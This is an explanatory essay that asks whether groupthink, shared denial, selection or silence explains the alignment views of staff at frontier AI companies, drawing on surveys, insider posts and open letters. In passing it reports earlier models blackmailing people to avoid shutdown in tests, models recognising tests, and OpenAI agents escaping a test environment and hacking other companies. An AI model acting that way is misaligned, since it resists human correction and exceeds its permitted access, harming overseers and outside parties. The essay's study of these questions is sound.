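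This version ignores the discounting of future payoffs and any direct cost of suppressing the news, and it assumes that people deceive themselves completely. In Bénabou's main version, they know that they tend to dismiss bad news, so they only partly trust their own optimism. The same group can then settle into either shared realism or shared denial, for some values of *s*, if

(1 − *q*) × (*G* − *B*) < (1 − *a*) × (−*B*)

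where *q* is the chance that the news is good. Denial can therefore sustain itself most easily when people had good reason for hope at the start and when their colleagues' mistakes would hurt them badly. With *q* at 0.9, the invented numbers meet the condition, since 2 is less than 5.

Bénabou expects this in ventures built on new and complex technology that will probably be profitable but could end in disaster. Worse news doesn't always make such a group more realistic, because although it makes each person's own mistake more harmful, it also makes the truth more frightening if colleagues are carrying on regardless.

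Denial should also spread mainly from the top down. Workers can lose their jobs when a manager ignores bad news, but the manager is harmed less when workers ignore it, so workers have more reason to share the manager's illusions than the manager has to share theirs. This is another reason why a leader's opinion might matter so much. In Bénabou's account, a leader could change subordinates' beliefs without holding a meeting, whereas Janis's leader influences a discussion.

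### What the model assumes and how it has fared

Bénabou's model assumes that group members share a fate they can't easily escape, that their expectations about the future affect how they feel now, and that they have some control over what they notice and remember. It leaves out most of Janis's theory, since members needn't like one another, want to conform or fear punishment. They also all have the same information, unlike the members of a group in a hidden profile.

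There is some evidence for that control. *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (Bénabou, 2021) describes a study of 239 managers of food and drink stores who competed for quarterly bonuses. The researchers paid them to recall a recent ranking accurately, yet 68% remembered a better one than they had received. Laboratory results are less consistent. Some experiments find that people respond less to bad news about themselves than to good news, while others find no difference.

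*Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) is the most direct test of whether avoiding the truth is contagious. The researchers told 465 people, in 17 groups, that they might have to listen to human screams through headphones at the end of the session. Each person could find out immediately whether this would happen, or wait. Each person who found out early made any screams slightly quieter for the whole group, which gave people a practical reason to ask.

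The researchers told some groups that 80% of an earlier group had avoided finding out, and told others that only 20% had. Of those told 80%, 33% avoided the information, compared with 24% of those told 20%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People who expected many others to avoid the information also expected to feel worse if they learned that the screams were coming, but no different if they learned that the screams were not coming. Bénabou's theory predicts this pattern, but a simple wish to copy others doesn't explain it.

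The researchers asked people whether they would want the information for each share of the group that might avoid it. About 42% always wanted to know and just under 9% never did. About 40% let their choice depend on the others, but half of these became keener to find out when more of the group avoided the information. The experiment tested whether people avoid news, which Bénabou covers in a second version of his model. It didn't test whether they dismiss news they have already received, which is the more serious charge against a company whose staff have read the safety results.

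Optimism can also spread more simply, perhaps because people trust a colleague more when the colleague's opinion is welcome. Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, paired people who had both scored in the top half of an intelligence test or both in the bottom half, without telling them which. Each person estimated the chance of being in the top half and then saw the other's estimate. Pessimists moved toward their more optimistic partners, but optimists did not move toward pessimists, so people in the bottom half became more mistaken. The pattern did not appear when people were assigned to groups at random, which gave them nothing to be proud of. Nobody's payment depended on a partner's belief, so Bénabou's mechanism can't explain the result.

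Both partners then saw a test result that they knew was 75% accurate, which largely corrected the extra optimism. Staff of an AI company may rarely get such a clear signal about alignment. In *Are Biases Contagious?*, Grunewald, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) found that communication between like-minded people instead reduced their motivated beliefs, except when they had first seen a variety of outside opinions. So it is uncertain whether talking to each other generally makes optimists more optimistic.

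For evidence from outside the laboratory, Bénabou cites a study of the 2008 financial crisis by Cheng and colleagues. It found that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages for sale were more likely than property lawyers, or analysts who covered other industries, to buy a house at the peak of the bubble. Employees of the energy company Enron held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares, and most never sold before it collapsed. These choices suggest that the confidence was sincere, since people who were only pretending would probably have kept their own money out. They don't show that denial produced the confidence, because someone who already expects house prices to rise may be more likely to take a job in mortgages.

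### Doubters who stay and say nothing

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken introduced the term "organizational silence" in 2000 for the widespread tendency of employees to keep quiet about problems at work. They traced it to a shared belief that speaking up is useless or dangerous. In their account, managers encourage this belief when they fear criticism or assume that they know best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization.

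In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss, most often because they feared others would think badly of them. The sample is small, and someone who kept quiet once in a career counts the same as someone who does so every week. The figure shows that silence is a common experience, but it doesn't measure how many concerns go unraised in a company.

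Silence also misleads other doubters. Suppose seven members of a ten-person team privately doubt that a product will be ready on time, and each would say so if she thought two others agreed. Nobody has spoken, so each of the seven believes she is alone. This is the pluralistic ignorance that Schanck described, and an anonymous vote could quickly end it. In 2005, James Westphal and Michael Bednar found that outside directors on American corporate boards also underestimated how many of their fellow directors shared their concerns about the company's strategy. This made them less likely to voice those concerns when the company was doing badly.

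Self-censorship and an illusion of unanimity are two of Janis's symptoms, but here they can arise without a close-knit group or a crisis. People who keep quiet about their doubts can also come to believe what they think everyone else believes. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found in 1993 that Princeton students wrongly thought their peers were more comfortable with drinking on campus than they were themselves. Over a term, the men's attitudes moved toward this imaginary norm, but the women's did not.

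Bénabou doubts that silence can explain the worst failures, because in several of them a confidential warning reached the person in charge. An Enron vice-president wrote to the chief executive, and a governor of the Federal Reserve warned its chairman, Alan Greenspan, before the financial crisis. Neither warning changed much. An anonymous reporting channel may therefore help if a company's staff are afraid to speak, but not if its leaders don't want to hear warnings.

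### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares these explanations with Janis's, in which members internalize the group's view. Bénabou's model does not include departures, so its prediction about people who leave is an extension of his argument.

| Explanation | Private beliefs | Newcomers | Leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Sincere optimism | Arrive optimistic and don't change | Were more doubtful than their colleagues from the start |
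| Shared denial | Sincere optimism, which people act on with their own money | Grow more optimistic as their stake in the company grows | Find bad news easier to accept once they have less at stake |
| Silence | Doubts that colleagues don't know about | Keep their doubts but learn not to voice them | Voice doubts they had all along |
| Groupthink | Sincere optimism, with doubts suppressed | Lose their doubts as they grow close to the group | May recover their doubts away from the group |

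An anonymous survey could distinguish silence from the other three explanations, and a record of what people believed before they joined could identify selection. Shared denial and groupthink are harder to separate, because in both cases people sincerely change their minds after joining. One could compare members of the same team who own different amounts of company stock. If those with more stock became more optimistic and equally close colleagues with less did not, that would be evidence for denial. But optimists may also choose to keep more of their stock, so the comparison would need to follow people from the time they were hired.

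Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same company. After a year, the imaginary AI company has about one pessimist for every five optimists. If it assigned people to teams of six at random, about a third of the teams would have no pessimists. In the experiment on choosing a pilot, groups that began without disagreement seldom found the best candidate, and a company can create such groups through hiring alone. Most of the other teams would have only one or two pessimists, who might keep quiet because they were outnumbered. The doubters on the ten-person team only believed they were outnumbered.

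## What staff of AI companies say they believe

People at frontier AI developers have expressed mixed views about alignment in public, though critics who blame groupthink for optimism about alignment assume that these people are optimistic. Several well-known safety researchers at Anthropic think AI might kill everyone, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed a request for a way to slow AI development. Others at the same companies think alignment is going better than they once expected. All of them chose to speak, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

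### The survey nobody has published

A confidential survey of staff would come closest to settling the matter, provided it gave results by company, team and length of service. A company-wide average could hide the worries of a small safety team among the answers of thousands of people in sales and product engineering. Results by length of service would help show whether staff already held their views when they were hired or changed their minds later, especially if researchers surveyed the same people again after a year or two.

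The survey would have to be confidential because people may voice less concern in front of colleagues than they feel. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a survey of whether staff of AI companies expect alignment to succeed. The closest is a questionnaire that AIWI, a nonprofit promoting protections for AI employees, developed with Coventry University. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI can answer it anonymously, and AIWI has promised a report. Its questions cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them and how companies handle the concerns they hear. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies. The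 results could help show whether doubters keep silent, but not how many staff expect alignment to succeed.

A survey would also need a high response rate. Suppose 30% of a company's staff reply, and 70% of those are optimistic about alignment. Those optimists are 21% of the company. The true share of optimists could then be anywhere from 21%, if everyone who didn't reply is a pessimist, to 91%, if they are all optimists.

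### Danger, difficulty and whether to build

Journalists often treat an employee's estimate of the danger as a measure of faith in alignment. The two are different, as a rough formula for the danger from misaligned AI shows:

chance of extinction = chance that developers build very capable systems × chance that alignment then fails × chance that the failure kills everyone

Two engineers can agree on the risk of extinction even if one is optimistic about alignment and the other is pessimistic. Suppose both put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, and both think a failure of alignment would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. The optimist thinks developers are 80% likely to build very capable systems in that time, and that alignment has a 25% chance of failing. The pessimist thinks developers are only 25% likely to build such systems so soon, but that alignment would have an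 80% chance of failing if they did.

Published estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, are even harder to interpret because people in the field use the term for several kinds of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* counts people using AI to design biological weapons among them, which could happen even if the AI did exactly what its users wanted.

People's estimates of how large the risk is and how hard alignment will be don't determine whether they think their own company should build very capable systems. An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 20% may want a careful company to build them before a careless one does, while another who puts it at 1% may think that no company has the right to take that risk.

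### Surveys of neighbouring groups

Researchers have surveyed several groups close to frontier developers, but none of these surveys sampled the companies' staff as a whole. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind. One question was how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 30%.

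So at least half of those respondents thought alignment would more likely than not avert such an outcome, though they considered the risk serious enough to work on. The two-engineer example allows for this combination. But the sample is small, and fewer than two in five of the people Bensinger contacted replied. The answers are also five years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a similar survey. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers released, the median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The mean was 34%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher figures. These people attended because of their role in reducing such risks, so their answers don't show what a typical engineer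 at OpenAI believes.

Severin Field's 2025 survey covered a broader group of 111 AI experts, 78% of whom agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

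If the same were true inside AI companies, some of the optimism there might come from not knowing the arguments rather than from pressure to agree. But the survey doesn't show whether the optimism or the unfamiliarity came first, and people who aren't worried about AI have little reason to read about the dangers.

The most direct comparison of company and university researchers comes from a study published in 2026, based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several American universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. University researchers were more sceptical than company researchers that automation would lead to explosive progress.

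Company staff may expect faster progress because they share an inflated view of their own technology, because they have seen more capable systems than their university colleagues had, or because they already expected rapid progress when they joined. The two groups differ on how fast AI will improve, not on whether alignment will work. If anything, someone who expects explosive progress has more reason to worry about alignment, because there will be less time to achieve it. Twenty-five people are too few to estimate how common either view is.

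### Two assessments from inside Anthropic

Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, has given the fullest statement of optimism by an insider. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he argued that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Researchers give the first system a scenario to use, such as running a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace.

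By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

Leike gave more weight to how simple the remedies had been. In tests by Anthropic's researchers, earlier models had blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. The researchers made some extra training data and prompts to address this kind of behaviour, and its rate in their tests fell to almost zero.

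Leike thought that only a small part of the improvement came from models behaving well because they recognised a test. His team had found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. When they removed it, the model became both less aware and less misaligned.

He also described what remained unsolved. Researchers can still read and understand what today's models do. Once they can't, he wrote, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust. His team had spent much of 2025 on tasks whose answers are hard to judge and had made little progress.

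Leike hopes that humans won't have to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) by themselves. They would only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He expected to get there through a series of small improvements to existing models. He had never been more optimistic, but he warned against being too optimistic.

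Leike was nervous enough earlier in 2025 to write an internal memo about his concerns, so he didn't simply keep an opinion he arrived with. He says test results changed his mind. That makes his view more credible, though the tests were his own company's and the success was partly his own team's.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had reached a gloomier conclusion from much the same evidence in November 2025. He first made the argument in a document for colleagues and published a version about a month later. Like Leike, he considered current models fairly well aligned. But he thought that researchers had met only the easy version of the problem, for three main reasons:

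- People can still check a model's work. No company has yet had to oversee a system whose actions are too complex for them to follow.
- The misaligned models that researchers have found were bad at hiding it. Many wrote down their intentions in reasoning that anyone could read, and more capable models may not.
- Companies had done little training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business for profit. Training of this kind rewards a system for gaining money and influence, so it could produce one that seeks power.

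Hubinger thought alignment might be about as hard as building a steam engine, in which case fixing visible faults one at a time would be enough. He thought it might also be as hard as the Apollo moon programme, and that the evidence so far had done little to rule this out.

Leike and Hubinger agree about most of the facts, and both want AI systems to help with alignment research. They disagree about how much we can infer from good results on current models about much more capable ones. The disagreement cannot come from unshared information, as in a hidden profile, because Hubinger had discussed his text with Leike and thanked him for it. At least among Anthropic's alignment researchers, there was no illusion of unanimity.

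### The exchange of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching how to train AI models, resigned publicly in early September 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had done so but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly.

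Coxon was leaving, but two current employees publicly agreed with part of what he said. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and was speaking for himself, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that could "nudge" them toward better behaviour.

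*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several of Coxon's former colleagues endorsed his concerns. It also notes that top researchers have great leverage over their employers because they are so hard to replace. They may therefore be freer to speak than most staff, which is one reason not to treat them as a representative sample.

Hubinger's figure alone doesn't show that he is pessimistic about alignment, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 10%, or well above it, and still expect developers to succeed. His remark that Anthropic has no plan is better evidence of doubt, though the company might still find one.

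His estimate is hard to compare with others because they cover different periods. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of AI. That question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger seems more worried than the typical respondent was. If the chance were 10% in every decade, it would add up to more than 50% by 2100, about twice the median at the February summit, though few people expect the danger to stay constant.

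Some observers thought Hubinger's post was a deliberate attempt to make Anthropic's technology sound powerful. Axios notes that it appeared weeks before the company expected to sell shares to the public. If expressing alarm helps promote the company, an employee's alarm is weak evidence of what the employee believes. But Hubinger had made much the same argument to his colleagues almost a year earlier, when he had no outside audience.

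Marks also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If groupthink reduced people's doubts over their years at a company, we might expect senior staff to be the least worried. But this is one person's impression, and seniority isn't the same as length of service. Senior staff may also know more about the latest models, or have joined early because they were already worried.

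Other insiders have a different impression. In November, several employees of frontier developers told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Both accounts could be right, since Marks may have had senior researchers in mind rather than executives. Someone can also worry about extinction in general and still underrate the danger of a particular model that their company wants to release.

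Executives at both companies have expressed some optimism. According to Nolan, they have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more capable models usually follow their users' intentions better. They also hope, as Leike does, that AI will work out how to make later AI safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had recently expressed that hope, but he also thought it risky to race toward AI that improves itself and favoured binding rules to slow everyone down.

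OpenAI's staff said less in this exchange than Anthropic's. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wrote hours before Coxon's post about wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast, but was not sure. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board that week. He said publicly that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers built it without more robust alignment.

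### "Pacing the Frontier"

Individual posts are weak evidence of how many colleagues agree. The best-known attempt to gather numbers is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of AI companies published on July 28, 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the full text of the employees' letter. The signers see "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They think that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. Their one request is for the US government to back international work on "tools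 needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They use "automated" to mean that AI systems do the research that produces better AI.

The signers don't ask anyone to slow down now, and they never mention alignment. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

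The list had 1,134 signers on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. By August 2 the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask, who compared an early count of signers with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
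|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, against DeepMind's headcount | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The percentages are rough because LinkedIn's data comes from users' own profiles. The last figure is also too high for DeepMind, since some of the Google signers work outside it. Meta had 62 signers on the first day, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

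It would be a mistake to conclude that 90% of Anthropic's staff disagree with the statement. The share who signed depends on two things:

share who signed = share who agree × chance that someone who agrees signs

About half of Anthropic's staff agree with the statement if one in five of those who agree signed it, but only a fifth do if one in two signed. This uncertainty also affects comparisons between companies, since OpenAI could have as many supporters as Anthropic, in proportion to its size, if a smaller share of them heard about the statement in time or wanted their names on it.

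The signatures show that a substantial number of staff fear losing control of AI, but not that they think alignment will fail. Leike, Hubinger and Coxon all signed, although one is optimistic, one thinks the hard part is still ahead and one resigned six weeks later.

The 70 comments that akrolsmir copied from the site show the same range. Zachary Kenton, who leads a team at Google working on how humans can supervise AI, called oversight "a tractable problem" that needs more research and time. Alex Cloud of Anthropic was optimistic that a solution exists, but didn't think competing companies would find it alone. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. Michael Tontchev, who works on safety tests at Meta, thought the controls humans would need to stay in charge of superhuman AI were not on track to be ready. David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, feared every future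 he could see without a negotiated slowdown.

Some commenters disagreed about the request they had signed. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* cites Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he would rather governments planned it carefully than improvised it in a crisis.

The statement's wording made this breadth possible, and an alignment optimist could sign it without contradiction. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, thinks it was right to leave the nature of the danger ambiguous because more people could then sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the danger is far greater than most signers would say, criticised the ambiguity. He thinks that mentioning security measures and oversight encourages readers to believe ordinary techniques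 can handle superintelligence.

Staff could sign the statement without defying management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did four of the company's other co-founders. Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also signed, along with the chief scientist of Meta AI and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic endorsed the statement, and OpenAI expressed support for its aims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

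The number of signatures doesn't show how willing staff are to contradict their employers, since an employee might sign to please a boss who has already signed. Conformity of this kind can't explain the anonymous signers, who made up almost a quarter of the list on the first day and could expect no credit for signing. The statement is better evidence that open worry about losing control of AI is acceptable at these companies, including at the top.

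Current and former staff of frontier AI developers had already expressed this mixture of worry and hope in June 2024, in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They named human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, but they also hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help to reduce the risks adequately.

### Whether to keep building

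Far fewer staff have publicly supported stopping. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety, the ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 50,000 people had signed the call when the center published its report.

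The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counts 15 signers among current staff at three companies, with six at Anthropic, four at OpenAI and five at Google DeepMind. None was in company leadership. Nine months later, almost 1,100 people from the same three companies signed "Pacing the Frontier".

The gap suggests that many staff who fear losing control of AI don't want a ban on building it. It probably understates how many do, because calling for a ban on their employer's main project is riskier than signing a statement their chief executive has signed. Events between the two also gave staff new reasons to worry, so some who would not have signed in 2025 might sign now.

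By November 2026 the division had become more visible. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most capable internal models. Insiders now also disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem of controlling these models, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. Journalists seek out people with something to report, so we can't use these accounts to estimate how large each camp is.

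Staff who want to keep building AI don't necessarily think it is safe. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they worry about less responsible competitors, and Coxon described the same reasoning at Anthropic. An employee who accepts this reasoning can think alignment is unsolved and the chance of extinction is above 10%, and still work on the next model. If staff of frontier developers do share a questionable belief, it is more likely to be this argument for building than confidence that alignment will succeed.

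Working at an AI company does not prove that someone agrees with it. Swante Scholz signed "Pacing the Frontier" as a current Google employee and wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who signed as a current manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to keep it under control.

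## Which explanation fits the AI companies

Staff at frontier developers disagree about alignment, so groupthink can't have made them uniformly optimistic. It might still explain narrower agreements, such as a belief that today's models are well aligned, or that their own company is the right one to build the next models. Nobody appears to have published a record of these companies' executives deciding whether to train or release a model, so the evidence on how insiders come to agree is mostly testimony, along with a few outside reviews.

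### Who has called it groupthink

Few people who describe these companies use "groupthink" as Janis did. One online exchange comes close. A researcher considering a job at Anthropic listed three reasons why someone might hold an organisation's views: people choose employers they agree with, colleagues persuade them, and they want to keep being paid. The researcher expected the first two to explain most of any change in their own views, and thought persuasion was broadly good. A critic replied that people who believe they can resist groupthink are often wrong, and pointed out that the three reasons are hard to separate. If hiring and pay have already shaped what colleagues believe, a newcomer who doesn't care about money can still be influenced by it through their arguments.

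Steve Yegge's *The Anthropic Hive Mind* uses a similar phrase as a compliment. Yegge, a veteran software engineer, talked to nearly 40 people at Anthropic over four months, from co-founders to sales staff. Employees often called the company a hive mind run on "vibes". He describes a culture that an early employee called "the death of the ego". Every idea gets a friendly hearing and no central authority chooses between them, but anyone who upsets the balance drifts to the edges of the company and may leave.

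Yegge warns that the post is only a set of hunches, and it is about how Anthropic makes software. The treatment of people who don't fit in resembles the pressure on dissenters that Janis described. But Yegge doesn't say that any of them had doubts about alignment, and a company might push someone out just for being hard to work with.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, blames motivated reasoning and an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people". It describes how researchers who wanted to work on alignment found reasons to count other projects as alignment work. One such project let a language model browse the web, on the theory that being able to look things up would make it more honest. That project was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into the race to build more capable AI. The researcher also admits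 to once voting down a post that raised the subject of criticising AI companies, probably out of fear of alienating OpenAI.

According to the same essay, Paul Christiano argued within OpenAI against its early push toward larger language models, but the writer could find no public criticism from his years there. This differs from self-censorship in Janis's sense, because his colleagues apparently heard the objection. Outsiders didn't hear it and could easily have taken his public silence for agreement.

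Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described a wider culture in their 2024 study *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They examined the AI safety community's career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that these activities both recruit members and produce the community's knowledge, so recruitment and knowledge production reinforce each other. The community is mostly alarmed about AI, which makes its culture an unlikely source of optimism. But its members take jobs across companies, universities and policy organisations, so many safety staff learned to think about risk in the same places as their outside critics.

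### Hiring, departures and public silence

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has given a less dramatic account of life inside the company. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year Gao had been there, and recruits from Google and Amazon formed small groups that kept their old employers' cultures. Gao thought that for most staff, the job is just a job. They care about their pay, their families and whether their colleagues are pleasant, and their deep disagreements about where AI is going can go unsettled without any taboo.

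Gao also called selective hiring "very real". Many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who join and care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Gao knew of only one person OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries, and thought the circumstances were complicated. Most others who left had felt sidelined or unhappy.

In Janis's theory, stress makes group members suppress their doubts, while in Gao's account, stress drives the doubters away. Either process leaves a calmer group, but only the first changes anyone's mind. One reader replied to Gao that a company actively filters out worried people when it discourages them from applying and sidelines those already on staff. The effect on the remaining staff would be the same whether or not any manager intended this, and it could happen without anyone in management intending it.

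Gao's remarks are one employee's impressions, but they are more useful than most because they cover ordinary staff as well as the well-known researchers who post in public. Gao was also still at the company at the time, and so had less reason to blame it than a disappointed former employee would.

People who left OpenAI once had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and the company released former employees from the promise. Such terms can hide pessimism even though they can't make anyone optimistic, so silence from people who left before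 then is poor evidence that they were content.

Staff now publish a good deal, within limits. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was taking a job at the company. He was speaking only for himself, but he showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recounts only those events from 2022 and 2023 that he could share without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Yegge thought that Anthropic's employees had every incentive to stay quiet, since they expected to become enormously rich. An OpenAI employee who opposed any ban or pause on AI development publicly supported a colleague's freedom to say what he thought about the subject.

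All this concerns what reaches the public, while Janis's theory is about what group members say to one another. People who reveal nothing outside a company may still argue fiercely within it. The study Mousicos described is more relevant, because it involved AI workers who kept quiet in meetings, but fear for one's reputation is again a different motive from loyalty to a close group.

### Janis's antecedents at three companies

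The table lists a verdict on each antecedent for the three best-known frontier developers. "Supported" means that there is some evidence for the condition, not that it has led to groupthink.

| Antecedent | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesiveness | Supported by Yegge's impressions, but now disputed | Contradicted for the company as a whole | Unknown |
| Insulation | Mostly contradicted | Partly contradicted | Partly contradicted |
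| Promotional leadership | Supported for the company's strategy, unknown for particular decisions | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lack of methodical procedures | Mostly contradicted, though the procedures have serious weaknesses | Supported for containing models before the autumn of 2026, less so since | Unknown |
| Homogeneity | Supported for the early company, contradicted now | Contradicted | Unknown |
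| Stress | Supported | Supported | Unknown, apart from competition |

Yegge found almost everyone at Anthropic happy, with the solemn air of people who share an important task, which is close to what Janis meant by esprit de corps. But Vendrov now calls the company a massive organisation "with many silos and secrets", and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports conflict involving effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and people looking forward to the sale of the company's shares. Gao describes OpenAI as a collection of subcultures. None of this evidence covers the handful of executives who make the largest decisions, the only group at either company small enough for Janis's theory to apply.

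People at early Anthropic were probably more alike in outlook. When the company was recruiting Vendrov, it asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. But by Nolan's account, the founders shared a fear that AI could end humanity. If concurrence-seeking strengthens what members already believe, it should have made them more worried about alignment.

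Insulation is the condition with the best evidence, and most of that evidence counts against groupthink. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside AI developers might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese, reports that in October the company began giving six METR staff office space, company hardware and almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk.

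Earlier reviewers had worked under tighter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe a fairly light review for METR, based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic was less open about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

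A company can redact information without being insulated from outside views, provided that the people who make its decisions read what the reviewers write. It is harder to find out whether they do, and whether it ever changes their minds, than whether they let reviewers in.

Dario Amodei comes closest to Janis's promotional leader. He leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). He seems to promote a strategy more than a forecast about alignment. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. So if his influence narrows discussion among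 his staff, it is most likely to narrow discussion of whether to keep building.

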